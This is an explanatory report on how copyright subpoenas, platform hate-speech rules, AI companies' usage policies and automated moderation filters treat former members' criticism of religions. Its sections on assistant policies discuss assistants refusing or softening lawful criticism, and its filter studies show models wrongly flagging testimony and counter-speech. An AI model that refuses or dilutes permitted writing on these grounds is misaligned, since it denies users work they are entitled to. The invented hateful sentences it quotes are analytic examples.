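The Watch Tower Bible and Tract Society, which publishes the Jehovah's Witnesses' literature, has also used copyright law to identify its critics. The DMCA lets a copyright owner obtain a subpoena ordering a company to identify a user, without first filing a lawsuit. The user or the company can ask a judge to cancel the subpoena. Watch Tower had applied for more than 70 of these subpoenas since 2017, according to TorrentFreak's *Watch Tower vs. McFree*.

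In August 2018 a Reddit user called Darkspilver posted an advertisement for donations from the back of a *Watchtower* magazine and a chart of the personal data Watch Tower collected about its members. The organisation sent Reddit a takedown notice. Reddit removed the advertisement, and Darkspilver took down the chart voluntarily. Watch Tower then subpoenaed Reddit for the user's identity.

Darkspilver was a lifelong Witness who had not left. According to EFF, which represented the user, Darkspilver feared being expelled ("disfellowshipped," in the Witnesses' term) and then shunned. Winning the copyright argument would do little to help such a critic if they had already lost their anonymity.

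In 2019, a magistrate judge allowed the claim over only one of the two items and ordered that Darkspilver's name go only to Watch Tower's lawyers. The U.S. Copyright Office's *In re DMCA Subpoena to Reddit, Inc* (2020) states that he allowed the claim over the chart, but EFF says it was the advertisement. EFF is probably right, since the ruling, as quoted in Techdirt's *Federal Court Issues A Very Good Very Bad Decision*, questioned whether the chart was original enough for copyright.

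In March 2020 a district judge cancelled the whole subpoena. He found that both posts were fair use because Darkspilver had copied only what was reasonably necessary for non-commercial criticism and had not damaged the market for the magazine. The judge rejected Watch Tower's argument that the posts might have drawn readers away from its website, holding that copyright does not protect against losing an audience to criticism.

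Watch Tower also tried and failed to identify "Kevin McFree", who made animations criticizing the Witnesses. A judge rejected its subpoena on fair use grounds. Watch Tower then pursued a separate lawsuit over the same dispute but eventually dropped it, according to Public Citizen's *Watch Tower Drops Its Effort to Identify a Dissident Blogger*.

A more recent case had the opposite outcome. An anonymous Witness, known in court as J. Doe, built a website called JWS Library to show how the organisation's statements had changed over time. According to EFF, which represents Doe, the site offered research tools and an archive that included documents the organisation had suppressed, and users found failed prophecies and growing calls for obedience. Watch Tower sent subpoenas to Google and to Cloudflare, which provided security services to the site.

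On 21 July 2026 a federal court in New York allowed the Cloudflare subpoena. Goldman's account suggests that the outcome differed from Darkspilver's because Doe had copied more. Darkspilver had posted one advertisement and one chart, while Doe had put complete works online. The court accepted that Doe's research tools made new use of the texts. It did not accept that Doe needed to publish every text in full, because the tools kept working after the archive came down.

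A critic accused of quoting selectively has a good reason to publish the whole document, but the court said Doe could have posted the relevant parts or shown the full texts privately to doubters. Goldman faulted the court for treating the dispute as routine, although the organisation could expel Doe and had offered no evidence that it earned anything from licensing the texts. He expected an appeal.

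Critics may also find it hard to punish a bad copyright claim. A federal court in Massachusetts ruled in 2026 that a copyright owner may send a takedown notice based on a sincere belief, even if that belief is unreasonable and self-serving, according to *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (Gedlu, 2026). EFF, which represents the citizen journalists who brought the case, plans to appeal. The dispute did not involve religion, but the same reasoning would protect a religious organisation that sincerely believed every hostile quotation infringed its copyright.

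### Facebook's rule on ideas and institutions

A platform can also remove criticism under its own policy, without any outside campaign. A filter or moderator checks the post, sometimes along with some of its context, against written rules. On Facebook, a user can ask for another review and, if that fails, appeal to the Oversight Board, a Meta-funded body that hears a small selection of disputed cases.

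Facebook's hate speech policy had long protected people, not ideas. In the summer of 2021, the company added a ban on content "attacking concepts, institutions, ideas, practices, or beliefs" associated with a protected characteristic, if the content was likely to contribute to imminent physical injury, intimidation or discrimination against people with that characteristic. Its examples, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Facebook Will Now Ban Criticism of "Concepts, Institutions, Ideas, Practices, or Beliefs"*, were burning flags or religious texts, caricaturing religious figures and criticising ideologies. Facebook said it would previously have left such content up, and that specialised teams would now judge whether the context made it dangerous.

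Ex-Muslims of North America (2021) called on Facebook to reverse the change. Haider said that Facebook would be silencing people who had suffered discrimination "at the hands of the very institutions that the new standard protects". Her organisation had already complained to Facebook about malicious reports against former Muslims, and it thought the people who sent them could use the clause too.

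The organisation overstated the rule when it warned of "making institutions immune from criticism". Facebook's teams were supposed to consider whether a post could incite imminent violence, whether tensions were high because of an election or conflict, and whether the group concerned had recently suffered violence. They could also consider whether the speaker was a public figure or held authority. A former Muslim's essay on a Quranic verse would not normally meet that test, though a video of a Quran burning outside a mosque might meet it if posted during a week of riots.

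Its objection to the word "discrimination" was more reasonable. A moderator can look for evidence that a post may soon lead to an attack, but it is much harder to judge whether an argument against a doctrine will contribute to unfair treatment of believers. The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy also objected that the clause could cover ordinary political argument, including during elections. None of the critics gave an example of testimony removed under the clause, which was then only weeks old.

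Meta rewrote the wider policy in January 2025 and renamed it *Hateful Conduct*. In late November 2026, the policy still defined violations as direct attacks on people "rather than concepts or institutions" and listed religious affiliation among the protected characteristics. It also still contained the 2021 clause, almost unchanged.

Meta did relax other parts of the policy. It deleted "I hate", "I despise" and "I don't respect" from the listed examples of violations when they targeted people for a protected characteristic. It kept its bans on insults about people's character, including dishonesty, and on comparisons with devils or monsters. A former Witness who writes "I can't stand Jehovah's Witnesses" is therefore safer than she was in 2024, but "Jehovah's Witnesses are liars" still breaks the rule. The boundary is not entirely clear, because the policy's introduction still includes "expressions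 of contempt or disgust".

A moderator would still have to decide whether "They are heartless" in the invented paragraph refers to the elders or to all Witnesses, since the policy forbids insulting all Witnesses for their religion but not criticising a few for what they did. Criticism of religious leaders can also be hard to judge, because Meta gives some protection to occupations mentioned together with a protected characteristic. A moderator might therefore treat a sweeping insult against "Muslim clerics" as an attack on Muslims.

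The policy lets users share someone else's hateful speech to condemn it, if their intention is clear. This matters for former members, who often need to quote threats against them. In 2022 Haider predicted that Facebook would shut down her page if she shared a post about a mullah calling for the killing of ex-Muslims. If it did, the rule on hateful conduct would now give her grounds to appeal.

When Meta announced the 2025 changes, it also said it would generally wait for a user's report before acting on less serious violations. Filters should therefore remove fewer angry posts that no one has reported. But user reports now matter more, which could help the organised groups that send them in bulk.

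### A reformer on a list of extremists

The Southern Poverty Law Center made a similar mistake without using software when it listed the Muslim reformer Maajid Nawaz among "anti-Muslim extremists" in a 2016 guide for journalists. Nawaz, who ran the think tank Quilliam, hired lawyers in April 2018 and threatened to sue. The center settled in June, before any court had considered his claim.

The Southern Poverty Law Center said in *SPLC Statement Regarding Maajid Nawaz and the Quilliam Foundation* (2018) that it had thought the listing justified at the time, but had changed its mind after gaining "a deeper understanding of their views" and hearing from people it respected. According to Religion Clause's *SPLC Pays $3.375M For Wrongful Inclusion On Extremist List* (2018), the organisation said that the settlement would fund Nawaz and Quilliam's work against anti-Muslim bigotry and extremism,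 and that it would ask its insurer to cover the cost.

Some of Nawaz's positions did alarm other Muslims. The *Factsheet* from the Bridge Initiative, a Georgetown University project that studies Islamophobia, notes that in 2013 he argued for banning the face veil in public spaces, including schools. A woman who wears one could reasonably see that as a threat to her freedom, not just criticism of a practice. But Muslims disagree about the veil, and supporting a ban does not make someone an anti-Muslim extremist.

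The listing could also influence people who had never read Nawaz's work. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the settlement led the organisation's critics on the right to again urge media outlets and companies, including Google and Amazon, to stop relying on it. Any company that had used the guide to decide whom to exclude would have grouped Nawaz with people who wanted Muslims out of the country.

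## Where do law and AI companies' rules separate criticism from hatred?

International law and most AI companies' rules protect believers rather than beliefs, so both allow harsh condemnation of a doctrine or an institution. They differ most over insults aimed at everyone in a religion, which the law usually allows but some companies forbid their assistants to write.

### What human rights law allows

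The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to leave a religion and, in Article 19, freedom of expression. A state may restrict expression only through a clear law, only as far as necessary, and only for certain aims, such as protecting public order or other people's rights and reputations. Article 20 requires states to prohibit advocacy of religious hatred "that constitutes incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence". This doesn't cover speech that expresses hatred without inciting others, though "hostility" is vague enough that a government could stretch it.

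In 2011 the UN Human Rights Committee wrote in paragraph 48 of its General Comment 34 that blasphemy laws are incompatible with the covenant, except in the circumstances that Article 20 describes. States may not use such laws to punish "criticism of religious leaders or commentary on religious doctrine and tenets of faith", or to favour one religion over another or believers over non-believers. A former member therefore has the right to call a prophet a fraud, even if this offends many people.

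It is harder to say when hatred becomes incitement. The UN's Rabat Plan of Action, which experts adopted in 2012, contains a six-part test for deciding whether speech is serious enough to be a crime. The six factors are the social and political context, the speaker's status, the intent to incite an audience against a group, the content and form of the speech, how widely it spreads, and how likely and imminent the harm is (Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi, The Future of Free Speech, 2025).

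Under these six factors, a Russian minister who calls Jehovah's Witnesses dangerous during a wave of arrests comes much closer to incitement than a former Witness who posts the same claim to a support group with forty members. Former membership is not one of the factors, though a speaker's history in the religion may help show what he intended.

Courts apply the test to published speech. An assistant working on a draft can judge the content, but must rely on the user for most of what it knows about the audience, the writer's standing and the mood in the town where people will read the text.

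### The prosecution of Hamit Coskun

Even a court with the speaker in front of it can struggle to distinguish hostility to a religion from hostility to its followers. On 13 February 2025 Hamit Coskun, an asylum seeker from Turkey, set fire to a Quran outside the Turkish consulate in London and shouted obscenities about Islam, which he called "the religion of terrorism". A man came out of a nearby building, threatened to kill him, fetched a knife and slashed at him. When Coskun fell, a passing delivery cyclist kicked him. The police arrested both Coskun and the man with the knife, who later received a suspended sentence.

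Middle East Forum's *U.K. High Court Denies Prosecutor's Appeal Targeting Free Speech Activist* calls Coskun an "ex-Muslim", but he does not describe himself as having left Islam. He told Daniel James Sharp in a Freethinker interview that he grew up in a secular family, with an Armenian mother and a Kurdish father, and lived as a Marxist until he was 37. He told the London police that he had been an atheist since he was 15. He researched Islam in depth while in prison in Turkey, where the authorities held him until 2002 for belonging to a political party, and he has long experience of Islamist politics.

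Prosecutors first charged him with intending to cause harassment, alarm or distress to "the institution of Islam", as he recalled the wording to Sharp. They later replaced this with a charge of disorderly behaviour under section 5 of the Public Order Act 1986, which required them to prove that he had behaved this way within sight or hearing of someone likely to suffer harassment, alarm or distress. They also alleged a more serious version of the offence, for which they had to prove that he was motivated at least partly by hostility to Muslims.

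A magistrates' court convicted Coskun of the more serious version in June 2025 and fined him £240. In *Rex v Hamit Coskun*, the judge, McGarva (2025), agreed that the original charge had wrongly treated Islam as a person, and said that criticising a religion was clearly not an offence. But he did not believe Coskun's claim to oppose only the religion. Coskun had told the police that he had no problem with non-violent Muslims, but in the same interview he claimed that 99% of rapists were Muslim and described Muslims as invading countries and having as many children as they could. McGarva found that Coskun had "a deep-seated hatred of Islam and its followers", and that his views of the two could not be separated.

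Coskun appealed to the Crown Court, which heard the case afresh and acquitted him in October 2025. Southwark Crown Court's judgment, *Rex v Hamit Coskun* (2025), begins with the principle that English law has no offence of blasphemy and does not exist to prevent people from being upset. The judge and two magistrates noted that Coskun had not aimed his protest at a person and had stood alone, in daylight, for two or three minutes, outside a consulate, where people expect political protests. Passers-by did not hurry away or cross the road. The court did not count the attackers' anger against him, because it thought that one person's criminal reaction to speech should not easily make the speaker a criminal.

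The Crown Court did not need to decide whether Coskun was hostile to Muslims, because it found no disorderly behaviour. It noted that in England, showing hostility to a religious group is not a crime by itself and only makes another offence more serious. The acquittal therefore did not confirm his claim that he had no quarrel with Muslims.

Prosecutors then appealed to the High Court and lost on 27 February 2026. In *DPP v Coskun*, Warby and Obi (2026) considered only whether the Crown Court could rationally have reached its conclusions on the evidence, and held that it could. They did not consider religious hostility, because the appeal did not raise it. They also stressed that everything depended on context, so the ruling does not make every public Quran burning lawful. Prosecutors said they would review the ruling, according to LBC, but the acquittal stands. Humanists UK welcomed the result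 in *High Court upholds acquittal for Quran burning* (2026), but warned that public order law still lacked safeguards for people who cause religious offence.

An older case that the Crown Court discussed shows how much the target matters. Protesters had shouted "murderers" and "baby killers" at soldiers returning from Iraq and Afghanistan while the soldiers' families stood nearby, and the courts upheld some of the convictions. One judge pointed out that the protesters had gone beyond denouncing the wars and personally abused the soldiers in front of them.

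England has a separate offence of stirring up religious hatred, which requires threatening words and an intention to stir up hatred. Parliament limited this offence with section 29J, which protects "antipathy, dislike, ridicule, insult or abuse of particular religions" and of their followers' beliefs or practices. McGarva ruled that the section did not apply to Coskun's charge, but for a former member writing online, it comes close to expressly permitting her to insult the religion she left.

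McGarva and the Crown Court also approached the case differently, and an assistant could follow either approach. McGarva used Coskun's other remarks to work out what he meant by his protest. The Crown Court asked what Coskun had done and what effect it was likely to have. Suppose a user spends ten messages insulting Muslims and then asks for an essay against the doctrine of jihad. An assistant that followed McGarva might refuse, while one that followed the Crown Court would judge the essay by its contents and probable use. The Crown Court's approach would often be fairer to former members, who may say bitter things about believers before making a reasonable argument. But McGarva's approach can detect hatred of Muslims in people who have learned to say only "Islam".

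Judge McGarva accepted that Coskun's hatred came from his own and his family's experiences in Turkey, but still convicted him.

### OpenAI's rules

Companies can forbid their assistants to write things that people may lawfully say in public. OpenAI does this mainly through its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. Separate usage policies cover what people may do with its products. The October 2025 version banned threats, harassment, defamation and hate-based violence, but not hateful speech in general.

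In February 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec barred "hateful content targeting protected groups", with religion among the examples, and specifically mentioned slurs and insults, according to Reason's *AI Should Empower People to Explore, Debate, and Create Without Arbitrary Restrictions*. The rule protects groups of people and does not mention doctrines or institutions. OpenAI has revised the document several times since, most recently on 18 August 2026. The summaries in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to the rule, but they also refer to small edits without describing them.

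A rule's rank matters as much as its wording. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that users can change the model's defaults but cannot override its "hard rules". If a user asks the model to mock him, it should generally comply, because his request outranks the default against abuse. A request to mock Latter-day Saints is different because *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* listed the ban on hateful content among the "platform" rules, the highest level at the time, which users could not override.

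OpenAI gives critics considerable freedom below that level. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described a model that avoids pushing an agenda but is willing "to explore any topic from any perspective". Within the safety limits, users may explicitly choose a text's point of view. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it breaks the rules if it insists that the user first justify the business ethically. By the same logic, a former Scientologist who asks for an essay against Scientology should not have to explain her objections first.

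If she does explain, that can help the model understand her. OpenAI acknowledges that a model "rarely knows the user's full situation" and must rely on what it can see in the conversation. But the February 2025 summary contains no exemption for people who once belonged to the group they want to insult.

OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target and acknowledges that its models do not yet follow it fully. When a model refuses a user's request, the cause may be a rule or the model's poor learning of that rule.

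### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, relies more on judgement. The constitution it published in January 2026 mostly explains how Claude should weigh competing considerations. Its short list of absolute prohibitions covers matters such as weapons capable of mass casualties, but not hate speech. For a hostile essay about a religion, Claude therefore has to weigh possible harm to believers against the value of free expression and access to information.

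Anthropic wants Claude to be willing to make the strongest case for positions it does not hold, in terms that people who hold them would recognise. It does not consider persuasive writing dishonest when a user requests it, and it treats unrequested moral lectures as a fault. A former Muslim who asks for the best case against the divine origin of the Quran should therefore get an essay that makes that case. If she asks only whether the Quran is of divine origin, she should expect a more balanced answer, because Claude is supposed to be even-handed on contested questions by default.

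A user's history with a religion can affect Claude's answer, but it doesn't guarantee that Claude will help. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would work best for all of them. The context and the user's stated reasons can make Claude more or less willing to help. Most people who write "I left the Witnesses last year, help me explain why" are probably telling the truth. The few who are lying gain little, because Claude should help them criticise a doctrine even if they were never members.

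Anthropic's usage policy sets separate limits on its customers. The mid-2025 wording quoted by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues prohibited inciting or promoting "hateful behavior", as well as discriminatory practices against people because of religion "or any other identifying trait". This wording protects people and mostly addresses conduct. Having left a religion is also an identifying trait, so the policy seems to prohibit a post urging employers not to hire apostates.

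### Google, Meta and xAI

Google's much shorter rule, as of mid-2025, barred users from engaging in "hatred or hate speech" and did not name the groups it protected. Google allowed exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighed the harm. A former member's testimony could qualify as documentary, but Google did not explain how it decided whether an exception applied, or mention the speaker's own experience.

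Under Google's guidelines for its Gemini app, as they stood in 2025, the assistant should avoid statements that dehumanise people or call for discrimination against them because of a legally protected characteristic, including suggestions that a protected group is inferior or fundamentally evil. That wording allows attacks on a scripture and a good deal of rudeness about the people who revere it.

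Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 4, released in April 2025, prohibited harassing or abusing individuals and groups, and discriminating in areas such as employment and housing. It did not protect beliefs, and it had no special provision for persuasive writing or for a writer's experience of a religion. Meta has separate, stricter rules for Facebook posts, so a user could write something with Llama 4 that Meta's moderators would take down.

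xAI, the developer of Grok, had no hate speech policy at all in mid-2025. Its terms of service merely warned that the chatbot might produce coarse language or crude humour if users invited it. That left a critic of any religion free to ask for almost anything lawful, but it also gave believers no written rule to point to when Grok insulted them.

### Are the rules too vague?

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues compared the usage policies and terms of service of eight AI developers, collected in May and June 2025, with the standards of Article 19. They checked whether each hate speech policy identified the people it protected, the reason for the restriction, the kinds of speech it covered and any users it exempted. Only Mistral, a French company, clearly defined the protected groups. None of the companies adequately explained why it restricted hate speech, and none clearly exempted any users,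 such as journalists.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek had the worst wording for insider critics. It prohibited "hateful", "offensive" or "vulgar" content. A believer may well find a denial of his prophet offensive, so a ban on offensive content can protect a doctrine without mentioning religion. A ban on insults against religious groups may have other faults, but it at least focuses on people rather than doctrines.

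Phrases like Anthropic's "any other identifying trait" may be the best protection for people who have left a religion, because lists of protected groups rarely name them. The researchers nevertheless wanted closed lists, because users can't predict what an open-ended one will cover. Their scoring was also odd in giving xAI 11 of 16 points for its terms and policies, more than any other company, although it had no hate speech rule to assess. Having no rule is less restrictive than having a vague one, but it leaves former members unable to predict what Grok will refuse.

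The researchers recognised that human rights treaties do not bind companies, and that it is unclear how far the standards apply to a conversation that only one person can read. An essay in a chat window cannot incite a crowd until somebody publishes it, which weakens the case for strict rules on private drafting, although a user can publish it within seconds.

Companies have reasons to prefer broad wording. The researchers mention reputational risk and the wish to avoid regulators' attention, and OpenAI lists maintaining its "license to operate" among the goals behind the Model Spec. Broad wording is also harder to get around. If a company bans only a list of slurs, hostile users will invent new ones, but a general ban on demeaning people for their religion will cover those too. And a company that operates in dozens of countries may not want to write a separate definition of religious hatred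 for each.

OpenAI has argued against relying on broad wording. If the only rule were to "be helpful and safe", it wrote, people would have no way to debate what a model should refuse, and the model would make all those decisions itself. The same argument applies to "hate speech". If a company never defines the term, a former member can't show that an assistant has misapplied it.

### Five sentences under the rules

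Consider another invented paragraph, which a former Jehovah's Witness asks an assistant to write up from her notes:

> The teaching on blood transfusions is barbaric. The elders in my congregation knew a man was abusing children and they hid it. When I left, the whole congregation shunned me. Jehovah's Witnesses are all brainwashed. They don't belong in this country.

The sentence about blood transfusions condemns a doctrine. General Comment 34 protects that sentence, and so would section 29J if anyone accused her of stirring up religious hatred. None of the rules quoted from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta forbids it, and xAI had no relevant rule. "Barbaric" is a strong word, but the Witnesses' refusal of transfusions can lead to deaths, and she is entitled to use the word. An assistant that replaced it with "controversial" would soften her argument with no rule to justify the change.

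Her accusation against the elders is much more serious, but she is accusing particular men of something they did, not attacking people for their religion. The relevant law is defamation law. Article 19 allows states to protect people's reputations, and OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies also prohibited defamation. Her experience matters more for this claim than for any other in the paragraph. An assistant can't find out whether the elders hid abuse, but it can ask what she saw, what others told her and whether she plans to name anyone. If she heard it from her sister, the sentence should say so.

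Hate speech rules don't apply to her account of the shunning either, because she is describing what happened to her and blaming the members of one congregation. "The whole congregation" may be an exaggeration if some members still talk to her, but that is a question of accuracy, and an assistant could ask her about it.

Nearly all the companies' rules count against "They don't belong in this country", because it calls for excluding people over their religion. That fits Anthropic's ban on promoting discrimination and Google's guidance on statements that advocate it, and it plainly demeans a protected group under OpenAI's rule. Meta's ban on abusing groups probably covers it as well. xAI had no written rule against it. Whether international law prohibits the sentence depends on the circumstances. On a blog with a few dozen readers, it is ugly but unlikely to amount to criminal incitement. In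 Russia, it could help to justify further arrests. Her years in the religion do not change what the sentence proposes. If she means that the organisation should lose its tax privileges, an assistant can write that instead, because it is an argument about an institution.

The law and AI companies' rules differ on statements like "Jehovah's Witnesses are all brainwashed." This is generally legal because it doesn't urge anyone to do anything, and although it is insulting, Parliament removed insults from section 5 of the Public Order Act in 2013. Someone who screamed it at a Witness family on their doorstep might still commit an offence, because a court could find it abusive and likely to distress them.

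OpenAI's February 2025 wording gives an assistant a reason to refuse, since the sentence appears to insult a religious group. Anthropic's mid-2025 policy is less clearly against it, because calling people brainwashed does not promote discrimination, and Claude could reasonably treat the line as part of a one-sided argument. Google's ban on "hate speech" might or might not cover the sentence. Its Gemini guidelines would cover it only if "brainwashed" implies that Witnesses are inferior, which is a strained reading. It is also unclear whether one sweeping remark counts as abuse of a group under Meta's policy. xAI had no rule to apply.

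"Brainwashed" is hard to judge partly because it can mean either that Jehovah's Witnesses are too stupid to listen to or that an organisation has manipulated them against their interests. Many former members use it in the second sense and include themselves. A Witness who has thought hard about her faith may find both meanings insulting, because both imply that she has no reasons of her own for believing.

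Instead of refusing or writing the sentence as it stands, an assistant could suggest "I was brainwashed, and so was everyone I knew there". This keeps the accusation against the organisation but limits it to people the writer knew, and no company's rule clearly forbids it. But she can reject the change, and if she insists that she means all eight million or so Witnesses, the wording of OpenAI's rules gives its assistant a stronger reason to decline than the wording of Anthropic's does.

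## Why do automated filters mistake testimony for hate speech?

Most filters score a post by how closely it resembles texts that people have labelled as hateful. Testimony often resembles these texts because a person describing how a religion treated her will name its members, repeat what they said to her and sound angry.

### One post, one score

Suppose a woman who has left Islam writes this invented post in a support forum:

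> My brother sent me this last night: "Apostates deserve to die, and Muslims who protect them are no better." My mother read it and told me to apologise to him. I hate this religion and what it has done to my family.

The platform sends the text to a filtering model, which returns a score of, say, 0.82 for hate. The platform's threshold is 0.70, so it hides the post and queues it for a human moderator. The score reflects how much her words have in common with the hateful examples in the model's training data, not the probability that she hates Muslims.

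Whether a filter flags a post as hateful can depend on the chosen threshold. Perspective, a widely used tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that is now being withdrawn, scores text by percentage for attributes such as "toxicity" and "identity attack". *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) used a cutoff of 50% for identity attacks, while *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) used 70%. A post that scored 60% would count as hateful in the first study and acceptable in the second.

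The model usually doesn't receive the woman's earlier posts about leaving Islam, the name of the forum, or any sign that she was writing for people who have had similar messages from their own brothers. On a mosque's page, the same words might look like a provocation. A human moderator may be able to look up this context if the platform's software shows it and there is time.

Training data often lack this context too, so models trained on them can't learn to use it. For example, *Addressing religious hate online* (Ramponi et al., 2022) describes a collection of tweets about religion. Annotators saw each tweet anonymized and without the surrounding conversation.

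### Identity words and the HateCheck tests

The word "Muslims" can raise a post's hate-speech score by itself. If most of the training posts that mention Muslims are abusive, a model may learn to treat the word as a sign of abuse.

Röttger and colleagues designed HateCheck to expose errors of this kind. It has 3,728 short English test cases in 29 sets, each testing one ability. The researchers chose the abilities after reviewing earlier studies and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Many of the harmless sentences differ from a hateful one by a word or two, such as "I love immigrants" and "I hate immigrants". The test covers seven protected groups, but Muslims are the only religious one.

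The researchers ran the test on four models: Perspective, a commercial filter called SiftNinja, and two versions of the language model BERT, each trained on a different set of tweets. On neutral sentences such as "I live with two Muslims", one version of BERT was right only 21% of the time, the other 59%, and Perspective 84%. The two BERT versions had the same design, so the gap between them shows how much accuracy depends on the training data.

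Perspective did much worse on counter-speech, or replies that challenge hate. It let through only 16% of sentences that quoted hate to denounce it, and 4% of sentences like "No Muslim deserves to die".

HateCheck also includes abuse of groups that are not protected, such as "Artists are parasites to our society", which isn't hate speech under the researchers' definition. Perspective correctly let through 63% of these sentences, and the two BERT versions let through 36% and 60%. Angry posts about elders or church officials have much the same form, so a filter with this weakness may remove them even when the platform's policy allows them.

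SiftNinja correctly left 98% of the abuse aimed at unprotected groups unflagged, but mainly because it flagged very little. It flagged only 9% of the hateful sentences in the whole test.

HateCheck is now a historical test. Even a perfect score would not show that a filter can handle testimony, because the test's sentences average about nine words and can be classified without knowing anything about the writer or the conversation. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the approach to ten languages, including Arabic, and kept the counter-speech cases.

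### Quoted threats

The most violent words in the invented post are a threat the woman quotes from her brother. Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them, and a filter that doesn't make this distinction will attribute the threat to her.

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested automated filters on replies that experts had written to hateful statements. One reply repeats the claim that Jews are born greedy to explain that it comes from medieval stereotypes. GPT-4 labelled 8.9% of the replies as hateful, and Perspective flagged 20% as toxic. The samples were small, so the margin of error for GPT-4 was about five percentage points either way.

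The researchers also asked the models whether each text used or mentioned the offensive words. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate. Among replies to hate and misinformation combined, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of those it had misread this way, compared with 4.5% of the others. Adding instructions about the distinction to the prompt reduced the errors.

Gligorić and colleagues list personal testimony among the kinds of writing in which people need to mention harmful language, but they tested only counter-speech. Testimony may be harder to classify, because the woman reports her brother's threat without arguing against it, whereas the experts wrote to refute something. Someone writing quickly from memory may also leave out the quotation marks.

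### When annotators disagree

Moderation models learn from posts that people have labeled, and those people often disagree about what is abusive. Ramponi et al. collected tweets about Judaism, Christianity and Islam and had up to five native English speakers label each one. The annotators' agreement on whether a tweet was abusive was only 0.27, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. HateCheck's annotators scored 0.93 on a similar scale, but that test excludes disputed kinds of speech, such as offensive jokes, by design.

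The final English dataset used majority labels. If three annotators found a tweet abusive and two thought it fair criticism, a model trained on those labels would treat it the same as a tweet that all five found abusive. The researchers also published the individual labels, so others can study the disagreements. But they did not ask the English annotators about their religion, citing European data protection law, so nobody can check whether believers and former members judged the tweets differently.

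Annotators' instructions can also lead them to label insider criticism as hatred. Ramponi et al. included "criticism of subgroups by other Christians" in their category of hatred against Christianity, which could cover a reformer's complaint about her own church's leaders. One of their examples is an angry tweet that accuses Christians and Christianity of enabling sexual abuse and mocks someone's "stupid teachings". The label is defensible because the tweet generalises about Christians. But someone abused in a church might write almost the same thing, and an annotator who knew that might label it differently.

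### Islam or Muslims?

Even annotators who agree almost perfectly will label criticism as hatred if their definition of hatred includes it. Vidgen and Yasseri (2018), in *Detecting weak and strong Islamophobic hate speech on social media*, labelled 4,000 tweets as not Islamophobic (3,106), weakly Islamophobic (484) or strongly Islamophobic (410). They defined Islamophobic content as expressing "indiscriminate negativity against Islam or Muslims". Later researchers reused this definition, and Ramponi et al. adapted it to cover hostility to any "religion or its believers". "Indiscriminate" leaves some room for criticism, but the definition still puts contempt for a doctrine in the same category as contempt for people.

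Aldreabi and Blackburn (2023), in *Enhancing Automated Hate Speech Detection*, tested the effect of limiting the definition to Muslims. They collected 200,000 Reddit comments containing "Islam" or "Muslim", including many from r/exmuslim, a forum for people who have left Islam. They used keywords to select 2,000 of these comments, which annotators labelled under each definition.

The annotators labelled 1,022 comments Islamophobic under the broader definition, which included criticism of Islam's history or teachings, and 520 under the narrower one. Agreement between annotators was above 0.9 both times, so the difference came from the definition rather than careless labelling.

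The researchers trained a model on each set of labels and ran both models on all 200,000 comments. The number of r/exmuslim comments flagged as Islamophobic fell by 30%, from 4,284 under the broader definition to 2,997 under the narrower one. In r/DebateReligion, where people argue about doctrine, the number fell by 76%, from 373 to 89.

The total fell by only about 4%, from 51,492 to 49,383, even though the annotators had roughly halved their own count. The hand-labelled comments were not a random sample, so the two results needn't match, but the second model may also have kept flagging criticism that its definition allowed. Many of the comments it flagged combined the word "Islam" with swearing or compared Islam with other religions.

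These figures don't give a false-positive rate for former Muslims, because Aldreabi and Blackburn did not report how many of the 2,997 comments attacked Muslims. Some probably did. r/exmuslim had more flagged comments than any other forum under both definitions, but a forum about leaving Islam will also supply many of the comments that mention Islam. No similar count appears to exist for forums of former Latter-day Saints, Jehovah's Witnesses or Scientologists.

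### Do newer language models do better?

Platforms increasingly use general language models as moderators. These models can follow a long post better than older filters can, but in tests published in 2026 they still reacted strongly to offensive words.

In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) had GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open models apply separate rules to the same texts. One rule covered offensive wording but excluded mild, joking or quoted words unless they were severe, repeated or dominant. Another covered harmful intent on the writer's part and excluded quotation, criticism and reporting.

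On 20,000 public comments, GPT-5.2 caught 94% of violations of the wording rule, but flagged so many permitted comments that only 63% of its decisions were right. Under the intent rule, 91% of its decisions were right, but it caught only a third of the violations. A filter with both faults could remove a former member's post because she swears, while leaving up a polite post by someone who wants her old neighbours driven out.

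The labels this study treated as correct came mostly from another language model, GPT-4.1, whose ratings the researchers converted into labels with fixed formulas. Five people checked 200 examples, and their majority view matched the wording labels 82% of the time and the intent labels 84% of the time. Pairs of them agreed only about 70% of the time on these two rules, so some of the models' apparent errors are disputed cases.

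Chance and Chang studied words whose meaning depends on who is speaking, a problem closer to that of former members. They used 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed as expressions of pride or friendship. At least five annotators from the relevant community labelled each post. The researchers tested four general language models and four moderation systems, with Perspective for comparison.

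The systems' agreement with the annotators ranged from slightly worse than chance to 0.30. About 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only two systems beat this, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompts. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use, but its developers had built it to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts.

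None of the slurs concerned religion, but former members use language in a similar way. A former Witness who signs her posts "your friendly local apostate" is joking with people who have heard the word used against them, while an elder who calls her an apostate is using the word against her.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a fairly accurate filter can be wrong about most of the posts it flags if real attacks are rare. In an invented example, a forum for former members has 10,000 posts, of which 300 are real attacks on believers.

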